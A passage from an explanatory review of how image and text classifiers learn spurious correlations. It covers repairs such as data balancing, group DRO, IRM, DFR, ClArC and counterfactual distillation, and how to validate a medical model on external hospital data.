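This suggests pruning only the hard examples that contain the artefact. In a set of celebrity faces where some men but no women wore glasses, removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses considerably improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, didn't help. (The paper equates the 10% with 1% of the training set, but the counts in its appendix imply 2.5%.)

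When nobody has recorded who wears glasses, Mulchandani and Kim prune the hardest images in each class, whatever they contain. This works when the artefact is weak enough that images with it are spread evenly from easy to hard. It would fail badly on the tagged X-rays, because the hardest images would mostly be the 50 exceptions, and pruning those would leave 950 images in which the tag matches the disease perfectly.

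Mulchandani and Kim recognise this problem. For strong artefacts, they use group labels to prune the hardest examples only from groups where the artefact appears with the class it is linked to. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. They call these results state-of-the-art, but in their own comparison group DRO scored 77.7% on MultiNLI, and their lead over two other methods on Waterbirds is within the margin of error. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 92.5%.

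Pruning data for other purposes can make the problem worse. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing algorithms for shrinking datasets can produce highly biased classifiers. Choosing a subset that better represents exceptions to the correlation may require group labels, which developers typically don't have, as Fazla and Hashemi (2026) note in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*.

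### Adding examples that break the link

A developer can also create the missing images by copying each of the 1,000 X-rays, then removing the tag from the copy if the original had one or pasting one in if it didn't. This gives 2,000 images, 500 in each group, and an odds ratio of 1.

The edits have to be convincing. In the new set, 475 of the 500 tagged healthy images have a pasted tag and 475 of the 500 tagged diseased images have a real one, so a model that can tell pasted tags from real ones can again reach 95% accuracy on the tagged images. Replacing the real tags with pasted ones too would prevent this. The same precaution applies to any traces left by erasing.

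New examples can also be added without editing existing ones. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes how VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures, pairs each question with a second picture that gives a different answer. A model that ignores the picture can therefore get at most one of the two right.

Backgrounds are harder to change than tags, but image generators can now do it. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, used this procedure:

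1. One pre-trained model finds the object in a photograph, and another traces its outline.
2. A generator paints four new backgrounds around the object. For Waterbirds, two are water and two are land.
3. A network learns to represent pictures of the same object on different backgrounds similarly, and pictures of different objects differently.
4. The network then learns the labels, first with equally weighted groups and later with group DRO.

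In Waterbirds, 95% of the landbirds originally appeared on land. After step 2, four-fifths of the training images are split evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the share falls to 59%. The correlation between bird type and background is much weaker but still present.

Yadav and colleagues also used MetaShift, where training photographs mostly show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and a set of foxes and wolves from NICO++. For both, they tested the network on backgrounds that were absent from training. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

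| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Group DRO on the original images | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| Retraining the final layer on balanced data | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| Full method with generated backgrounds | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

The full method does much better than ordinary training, but retraining only the final layer works about as well on two of the three datasets. On the third, MetaShift, the full method is clearly better than final-layer retraining, though another method, which recombines parts of existing images, reached 78.3%.

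The generated images alone were not enough. Without step 3, accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, lower than group DRO achieved on the original photographs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the network has to learn explicitly that the background doesn't matter. Methods such as Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation also make edited images part of the training procedure.

### Testing the repair

A repair can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the artefact, so testing the repair requires a control that changes the data by a similar amount but leaves the correlation intact. The black shapes served as this control for the pasted tools. For pruning, the control is to remove the same number of examples at random. For generated backgrounds, a developer could give each waterbird a new water background and each landbird a new land background. If this helped as much as mixing the backgrounds, the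 benefit would come from more varied pictures and not from breaking the correlation. Yadav and colleagues don't report such a control.

Planting an artefact, such as Mulchandani and Kim's vertical line, is another good test because the developer knows exactly which examples contain it. However, a planted artefact may be easier to remove than a natural one.

The developer also needs group labels to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the final worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. It fell even for methods that don't use group labels in training. For the X-rays, someone would therefore have to record the tags in the validation set (the images used to choose settings) and find extra exceptions for it, since a random sample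 would contain too few.

### Can a dataset be fully balanced?

Balancing one known tag is a well-defined task, but a text dataset contains thousands of words. As Gardner and colleagues treated every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, Schwartz and Stanovsky asked what it would take to remove them all. They give an example with four film reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
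| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise pairs of words. If it learns that "very good" means positive, it will misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would require equal numbers of positive and negative reviews that say "very good", which would leave nothing to learn. More generally, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and keep enough useful ones.

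They also argue that full balancing is undesirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and readers assume this unless the text suggests otherwise. A model trained on equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients would not learn this default. It would make fewer mistakes about unwanted gifts but would learn less about gifts in general.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's third argument concerns datasets whose builders filter out every example that a current model solves easily. Larger models soon solve the remaining examples. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%. They take this as evidence that the larger models exploit subtler correlations, but the scores alone are not enough to establish this, because the models may also have improved at the task.

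Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default assumption does harm. They also cite Eisenstein, who concluded at about the same time that deciding which correlations are spurious requires domain knowledge. This suggests a reply to their main argument, because a developer who wants to break the link between a tag and a disease doesn't need to remove every correlation, and balancing the tag leaves the lungs just as informative. Their argument is much stronger against automatic filters, which remove whatever is easy to predict, whether or not it is spurious.

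Some researchers propose, among other changes, using richer training examples and letting models abstain. They gave a sentiment classifier a review that said only that the film was a great surprise and not what the writer had expected. A reader can't tell from this whether the writer liked the film, but the classifier, which had no option to abstain, called the review positive with 99.99% confidence.

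### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Most of these experiments deal with one artefact at a time. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two artefacts. A model has to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time.

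If a developer balances only the backgrounds, the object still predicts the label 95% of the time, and a model that used both cues can now rely on the object alone. It may then do worse than before on a city car in an alley next to a cow, because the alley no longer offsets the cow's effect on the prediction.

Balancing both artefacts by discarding images would remove 99% of the UrbanCars training set. The set has 4,000 images of each type of car, according to the paper's supplement, and both artefacts are misleading in only 0.25% of them, or 10 images per type. Cutting all eight groups to that size would leave 80 of 8,000 images. Each further independent artefact of the same strength would make the smallest groups 20 times smaller.

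Li and colleagues report that even methods designed to combat shortcuts reduced reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on others. They also found a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, where many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard network's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points. Accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points for a network trained on restyled images to make it less reliant on texture.

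That fits the idea that suppressing texture strengthened the watermark shortcut, but the comparison is inconclusive. The watermark lowered the second network's overall accuracy by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the first, and the second network was less accurate to begin with. Models trained on hundreds of millions of images or more were less affected, although none of those tested was unaffected.

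In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le and colleagues (2025) extract a smaller network from a trained one and report that this can reduce the effect of several spurious correlations at once, without labels for any of them. For language models, the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) lists the interaction between shortcuts as an open problem, particularly when the shortcuts are unknown.

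The surgery model could have this problem too, because surgeons direct both their tools and the light at the same place. Protserov and colleagues trained a model with both repairs, but for that model they report only how well it marks the zones. They don't report whether pasting in tools made a model more sensitive to the light. They could check this by running the lighting test on the model trained only with pasted tools.

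## Can training make a model ignore an artefact that stays in the data?

A developer can also leave the tags in the X-rays and train the model to ignore them. Some methods change the loss that training minimises, and others repair a model that has already learned the shortcut. Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Their test conditions resembled a small medical project, with few images and an artefact that predicted the label almost perfectly.

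### Changing the loss

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which did well in the balancing experiments, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

min_θ max_g L(g; θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L(g; θ) is its mean loss on group g. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that this objective is equivalent to preparing for the worst possible mix of groups, because that mix would consist entirely of the group with the highest loss.

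At each step, the network trains on every group, with more weight on those whose losses have been high. With the tag-only model, the weight would move to the 50 exceptions. A large network can memorise 50 images, so the method was combined with a strong penalty on large parameters and early stopping. Another change was to add C/√n to the loss of a group of n images, where C is a setting. This adds 0.2C for a group of 25 and about 0.05C for a group of 475, so small groups get extra weight.

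*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) uses data from several environments, such as hospitals. It looks for features Φ for which a single classifier w is the best choice everywhere:

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), such that w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

R_e is the average loss in environment e. Suppose the odds of disease in images with a tag are 19 to 1 at hospital A but only 4 to 1 at hospital B. The best classifier for A would rely on the tag more than the best classifier for B, so features that include the tag fail the condition. Features of the lungs meet it if they have the same relationship to disease at both hospitals. The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so developers normally replace it with a penalty. IRM requires a record of which hospital each image came from, but nobody has to look for tags. If both hospitals use tags in the same way, IRM cannot identify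 the tag as spurious.

Just Train Twice (JTT) treats the first model's mistakes as a stand-in for the missing group labels. If E is the set of training images that the first model gets wrong, the second model minimises:

L = Σ_{i not in E} ℓ_i + λ · Σ_{i in E} ℓ_i

If the first model reads only the tag, E consists of exactly the 50 exceptions, and λ = 19 gives all four groups equal weight. The first run must end before the model memorises the exceptions, because E would then be empty. Choosing λ and the length of the first run usually requires group labels for the validation images.

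### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that a network with a shortcut has also learned the right features and merely gives them too little weight. The developer freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on a set with equally many images from every group:

min_w Σ_g L(g; w, φ), with φ fixed

Here φ is the frozen part of the network and w is the last layer. This is the final-layer retraining that worked well for Ravuru and Srivastava on toxic comments. It requires group labels only for the balanced set, which can be fairly small; in the original experiments, this set was a quarter of the size of the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues, who proposed the method, recommend using images that the network has not trained on.

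### Penalising or removing the artefact

Several methods use explanations of the model's output to correct it. Right for the Right Reasons starts from a mask, drawn by a person, of the pixels that shouldn't matter, and penalises the model for being sensitive to them:

L = L_CE + λ · Σ_p (m_p · ∂F/∂x_p)²

L_CE is the usual classification loss, m_p is 1 for masked pixels and 0 for the others, and F is the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes. Masking suits a tag in a corner, but it doesn't help with an artefact that covers the whole image, such as a colour cast.

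The ClArC family (Class Artifact Compensation) works on the network's internal activations instead. It first estimates the direction in which the artefact moves them:

v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

Here a is the vector of activations at some layer, and q is 1 if the image has the artefact and 0 if it doesn't. For a yes-or-no artefact, v is the average activation of the images with the artefact minus the average of those without it. The images should all belong to one class, because otherwise v would also include the difference between sick and healthy patients.

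Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then scales v to length 1 and removes the artefact's direction from every image:

a′ = a − v · vᵀ(a − z)

where z is the average activation of images without the artefact. Suppose v points along the first of two coordinates, a tagged image has activations (5, 2), and the average untagged image has 1 in the first coordinate. The tagged image becomes (1, 2), and later layers can no longer tell that it had a tag. If the evidence of disease lies partly along the same direction, P-ClArC removes some of that as well.

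Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and fine-tunes the model with a penalty on its sensitivity to v:

L = L_CE + λ · (∇_a f(a) · v)²

where f(a) is the model's output as a function of the activations. Both versions need labels for the artefact, at least for a representative sample of images.

### Edited images and a teacher

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates new training images aimed at the model's own mistakes:

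1. A generator changes each image as little as possible until the model gives a different answer.
2. A teacher, normally a human expert, decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the developer adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. The other edited images are discarded.
4. The model trains further on the enlarged set.

The generator could change the tag-only model's prediction from "healthy" to "diseased" by drawing a tag. The teacher would see that the lungs were unchanged, and the image would join the small group of images of healthy patients with tags. Unlike the other methods in the comparison, CFKD can work even if that group starts out empty.

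| Method | What someone must supply besides the class labels |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training and validation image |
| IRM | The environment of every training image |
| JTT | Nothing for training, but usually the groups of the validation images |
| DFR | Group labels for a balanced set |
| Right for the Right Reasons | A mask of the irrelevant pixels |
| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Artefact labels for a sample of images |
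| CFKD | A judgement on every edited image |

### Eight exceptions to learn from

Delzer and Bender tested DFR, group DRO, the two ClArC methods and CFKD on five image datasets:

- **Squares:** synthetic images in which a small square is dark or bright. The artefact is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** celebrity faces, smiling or not. The artefact is how bold an added watermark is.
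- **Blond:** celebrity faces, blond or not. The artefact is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The artefact is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** ovarian follicles at an early or later stage. The artefact is their size.

For the first four, they made small datasets of 800 training and 200 validation images, each in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class and 2% of the other have the artefact. In the asymmetric version, the shares are 50% and 2%. In both versions, the smallest groups have only eight training images and two validation images. Follicles kept its natural, milder imbalance, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

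They first trained an ordinary network on each dataset, then applied each repair to that dataset's network. On symmetric Squares, the unrepaired network scored 97.5% on the validation set, but its worst-group accuracy on the test set was 1.8%. The table gives the mean of the test accuracies on the four groups, in percent. Methods that need group or artefact labels received the true ones.

| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
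|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
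| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD ranked first on six of the nine datasets and second on two, and Delzer and Bender conclude that it was the most consistently effective method. It was also the only method that made much difference on Blond, where the artefact is hardest to identify precisely.

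Some of this advantage comes from the set-up, because the teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the same dataset rather than a human expert. CFKD therefore had indirect access to data that the other methods lacked. With four edited images for each original, a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000, including many subtle edits to cancer tissue. Bender is also one of the developers of CFKD. None of this makes the figures wrong, but it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the experiment with a pathologist as the teacher.

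CFKD's results on the cancer images look less favourable when measured by worst-group accuracy. On symmetric Camelyon17, it reached 45.9%, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC and 53.9% for group DRO. On the asymmetric version, it reached 36.2%, lower than the 42.1% of the unrepaired network, while group DRO reached 75.6%. The researchers inspected the edited images but couldn't find out what had gone wrong. Across all nine datasets, CFKD's mean worst-group accuracy was 63.4%, only about three percentage points higher than RR-ClArC's.

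DFR probably did worse than it would in normal use. To keep the comparison equal, Delzer and Bender gave it no held-out images, so on every dataset except Follicles it retrained the last layer on 32 images that the network had already seen. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no loss to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR came second. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, because Delzer and Bender used it to repair a finished network, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training.

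### When the group labels come from heatmaps

In practice, labels for the artefact may not exist, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and even then they mostly had to draw the clusters by hand because automatic clustering almost never worked. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the 30 images that SpRAy put in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark belonged there.

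SpRAy also found artefacts the researchers had not planned. It grouped some Camelyon17 images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and celebrity faces by background colour. These groupings are useful to someone searching for unknown artefacts, but they don't provide labels for the artefact that person wants to remove.

The next table shows average group accuracy with true labels and then with SpRAy labels. CFKD doesn't use group labels, so its results stay the same.

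| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

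Most scores fell, as expected. On Follicles, the model repaired by RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels scored 68.8%, lower than the 72.5% it scored with no repair. But label errors can't explain all the changes, because the SpRAy labels for Squares were almost perfect and P-ClArC still lost nine points on the asymmetric version, while RR-ClArC gained seven on the symmetric one.

### Choosing a model with two exceptions per group

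Delzer and Bender attribute much of this instability to model selection, in which a developer tries many combinations of a method's settings and keeps the one that does best on the validation set. Here the validation set had the same strong correlation as the training set, with only two images in each of the smallest groups. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and classifying one of these images differently changes the average accuracy across groups by 12.5 points.

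A repaired model that gets only half of all exceptions right can look perfect in validation by luck. If its errors are independent, it has a one-in-four chance of getting both validation images in a group right, and a one-in-sixteen chance of getting all four right in a symmetric dataset. The search for P-ClArC covered 13 layers, two classes and two ways of estimating the direction, which makes 52 combinations before counting any other settings. If all 52 models were like this, about three would get all four exceptions right by chance.

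In several experiments, validation scores did not identify the model with the best test score. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC scored best on the validation set when it removed the artefact after the first layer, but best on the test set when it did so after the sixth. On Follicles, the chosen P-ClArC model scored 76.6% on the test set, while another that differed only in how it estimated the direction scored 81.1%. With SpRAy labels on Follicles, the validation scores of the best 20 RR-ClArC models were practically useless for predicting their test scores.

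Methods with few settings were less affected. Group DRO had only one setting that needed much tuning, and its gains were steadier than RR-ClArC's, though usually smaller. CFKD mostly used default settings. The researchers chose its training length by how often the teacher agreed that the class had changed, a measure that doesn't depend on the two exceptions.

Estimating a group's accuracy to within ten points takes about 100 images. If the group makes up 1% of the data, a random validation set would need about 10,000 images to contain 100 of them, so it makes far more sense to look for exceptions deliberately. A developer with only ten exceptions might do better to put most of them in the validation set, because a repair has little value if nobody can check whether it worked.

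Yang and colleagues are more optimistic about doing without group labels. On six datasets, they tested several rules for deciding when to stop training against an ideal rule that always picks the point with the highest worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 15.0 percentage points below the ideal rule's. Stopping at the highest *worst-class* accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, reduced that gap to 1.8 points.

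This improvement is easy to make, but it wouldn't help with the tagged X-rays. The tag-only model is right 95% of the time in both classes, so the worst-class rule would select it too. Four of the six datasets had one class much rarer than the other, and the rule naturally helps with that. Only MetaShift, the photographs of cats and dogs, had a spurious correlation and no such imbalance. There, the rule was hardly better than overall accuracy (a loss of 1.5 points compared with 1.9).

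### Why plain training sometimes does just as well

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) were much more sceptical of special training methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM and a form of DRO that treats each source of data as a group. They used seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons, and tested every network on a domain absent from its training data. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0%, DRO 65.5% and the best alternative 67.2%. Whichever way they selected models, no alternative beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

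In six of the seven collections, however, the domain changes how the images look but probably has no bearing on the label. For example, a drawing looks different from a photograph but is no more likely to show a dog. These collections test how well a model handles unfamiliar images, and they contain few shortcuts for a method to suppress.

The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relationship between colour and label changes from one domain to another. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models on held-out data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they selected on data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM could produce a better model, but it couldn't be identified using validation data from the training domains. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022)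 gives the same explanation, that the spurious correlation in the validation set misleads model selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept selection on test-domain data as a valid benchmark, partly because a developer who had labelled data from that domain could train on it.

Delzer and Bender mention the benchmark of Yang and colleagues among the studies with mixed results, but on spurious correlations its results were quite positive. It compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, and in the hardest setting nobody had labelled the artefacts in either the training or the validation data. Methods that normally balance groups balanced the classes instead. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

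| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 48.3 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| Mean of all 12 datasets | 59.9 | 60.1 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

The special methods helped with spurious correlations and rare classes, but did little for rare attributes and nothing for attributes missing from the training data. In a separate experiment on the datasets with spurious correlations, balancing the data for the last layer alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing the data for the rest of the network lowered it by 0.3 points. This supports DFR's assumption that the network has already learned the right features.

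DFR had the highest average in this benchmark but the lowest of the five repairs in Delzer and Bender's experiments. The amount of data probably explains most of the difference. The smallest training group had 56 images in Waterbirds, 574 in CXRMultisite and 1,387 in CelebA, while the smallest group in Delzer and Bender's experiments mostly had eight. Their networks also started from random parameters, whereas Yang and colleagues used networks already trained on a large collection of photographs. Retraining the last layer can only reweight features the network already has, and 800 images may not be enough to learn good ones. Yang and colleagues found that larger and more varied pre-training data consistently improved worst-group accuracy, so a better starting network may help as much as a special loss.

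They also warn against judging a repair by worst-group accuracy alone, because models that did better on it tended to have lower worst-case precision (precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct). A diagnostic model could become more accurate on untagged patients with the disease by calling more people diseased, but it would also raise more false alarms.

### Newer methods that need few labels or none

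Two recent methods try to work with few or no group labels. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for features shared by images of different classes for which the model makes the same prediction. For example, if a model predicts "diseased" for both a diseased patient and a healthy patient whose images both contain a tag, the features those images share inside the network may be spurious.

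The method freezes the network and learns a small set of directions such that the part of each image's representation along them is enough to produce the model's answer, right or wrong. It then retrains the last layer to minimise

λ · L_ori / L_spu

where L_ori is the loss on the full representations and L_spu is the loss when the classifier receives only the suspect part. To make this ratio small, the model has to be right about whole images and wrong when it has only the shortcut to go on.

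Zheng and colleagues report that this method made models more robust on a variety of datasets without any group labels. But like the tools that cluster a model's errors, it depends on the model making mistakes, in this case on held-out images, and there may be few of them. The tag-only model would make only about ten mistakes on a random 200 of the X-rays.

*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) uses very few artefact labels. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that converts another network's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for a single feature. The researchers measured how strongly each number correlated with the presence of the artefact, set the most strongly correlated 1% to zero, and converted the list back into ordinary activations. They left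 the original classifier unchanged.

They tested this on photographs of skin lesions, in which half of the benign cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones showed a coloured bandage. The worst group was therefore malignant lesions with a bandage, which a model with the shortcut would call harmless. For a network called ResNet50, worst-group accuracy in percent was:

| Method | 25 labelled images per group | 200 labelled images per group |
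|---|---|---|
| No repair | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| DFR | 20.6 | 73.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 74.8 |

With 25 labels per group, DFR made the model worse, while the autoencoder method worked as well as it did with 200. The autoencoder method reached 74.3% with labels for benign lesions only, which is useful because a clinic may have hardly any photographs of malignant lesions with bandages. Its accuracy also stayed about the same across a wide range of settings, until the researchers zeroed more than 70% of the numbers, so it depends much less on a good validation set than RR-ClArC does.

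However, the advantage depends on the network. With AlexNet, an older, simpler network, DFR overtook the autoencoder method on the skin photographs once it had 100 labels per group, and on Waterbirds it was ahead even with 25 (58.4% compared with 41.2%). Ahsan and colleagues suggest that their method works best when specific numbers in the autoencoder clearly encode the artefact. To find out whether this is true of a particular network, a developer has to test the repaired model on some labelled exceptions.

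## How is a model tested on external data before deployment?

Checking that a repaired model no longer relies on a spurious correlation requires cases where the correlation doesn't hold. The hospital that supplied the training data may have too few of these cases, but another hospital may have plenty. Testing there can also reveal an artefact that nobody suspected. The test needs planning because a model can do worse at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to spurious correlations, and a small test can miss a large drop in performance.

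### Choosing what should differ

The developer first decides whether the new data should differ from the training data in time, place, equipment or patients. The choice depends on where people will use the model and which artefacts it might have learned. For instance, if the model may have learned to recognise one make of scanner, testing it on data from a hospital that uses the same make won't reveal this.

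Later data from the same hospital are the easiest to get. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set it was developed from, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on another that ended in January 2022. The collection periods overlapped by more than ten months, so something besides time may explain the drop. A test on later data also isn't strictly external, and the tag-only model would pass it as long as the ward kept using its tags.

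A new hospital usually has different equipment too, so if a model performs worse there, testers can't tell whether the hospital or the equipment caused the drop. Testing at two new hospitals, only one of which uses a type of scanner that produced the training data, helps separate the two causes. The drop in the pancreas study was hard to interpret because several such factors changed at once.

The share of patients who have the disease also affects how often a model's positive results are right. Suppose a model catches 90% of diseased patients (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones (its *specificity*). If half the patients have the disease, 90% of its positive results are right, but if only 1% have it, about 8% are. A test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients therefore understates the share of positive results that will be false in screening, unless the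 developer recalculates it for the real disease rate.

The new source also has to supply both sick and healthy patients, or the test set will have an artefact of its own.

### Keeping the new source out of development

Using the external data to choose between models would spoil the test, just as training on them would. Suppose a developer has 20 models that each catch 80% of cases, and tests them all on 100 external patients with the disease. If the models' errors are independent, the best will catch about 87% by luck. Reporting that figure as the external result would overstate the model's sensitivity by about seven points.

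Before opening the external data, the developer freezes the whole system, including the network, the steps that prepare the images, and the *threshold*, the score above which the system reports disease. If each hospital will set its own threshold, the procedure for setting it also needs testing. The developer can write down that procedure in advance, apply it to one group of local patients, and measure the result on others.

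### Measures and pass marks

The developer should also choose the measures before the test, so that nobody can pick the most flattering ones afterwards. A useful set covers discrimination, calibration and performance by group.

*Discrimination* is how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones, and is measured by AUC, sensitivity and specificity. *Calibration* is how closely its predicted probabilities match the true rates of disease. Suppose the tag-only model gives a 95% probability of disease to every tagged X-ray and 5% to the rest. On the original 1,000 images, these probabilities are perfectly calibrated. At a hospital where half the patients are sick and tags are equally common among sick and healthy patients, the true rate is 50% with or without a tag. The slope of the true rate plotted against the predicted probability falls from 1 to 0.

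A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every predicted probability leaves the AUC unchanged, but a doctor who relies on the halved values would underestimate everyone's risk.

Results by group should cover any artefact that someone has recorded, as well as scanner, age and sex.

The developer uses a pass mark to make a decision from these results. It might require the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity to be above 85%. They also compare the external score with the internal one, using the same measure and, as far as possible, the same mix of patients.

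### How many patients are enough?

If a model catches a share p of the n patients with the disease, the usual approximation to the 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a measured sensitivity of 90%, this gives:

| Patients with the disease | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±13 |
| 100 | ±6 |
| 400 | ±3 |

If a model catches 18 of 20 cases, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity that runs up to 103%, which is impossible. An exact method is better for small samples, and here it gives 68% to 99%. The model could therefore be excellent, or it could miss almost a third of cases.

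If a model has a measured sensitivity of 90% in 100 patients with the disease, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is 84%. The model would narrowly fail a test that requires the lower end to be at least 85%. At the same sensitivity, it would need about 140 patients with the disease to pass. Patients without the disease don't count towards this total, so testing a model that detects a rare disease requires a very large dataset.

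Detecting a drop in performance is even harder, because both the internal and external scores are uncertain. If a model catches 90 of 100 internal cases and 80 of 100 external ones, the 95% interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 20 percentage points.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran one of the best-known external tests. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

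| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

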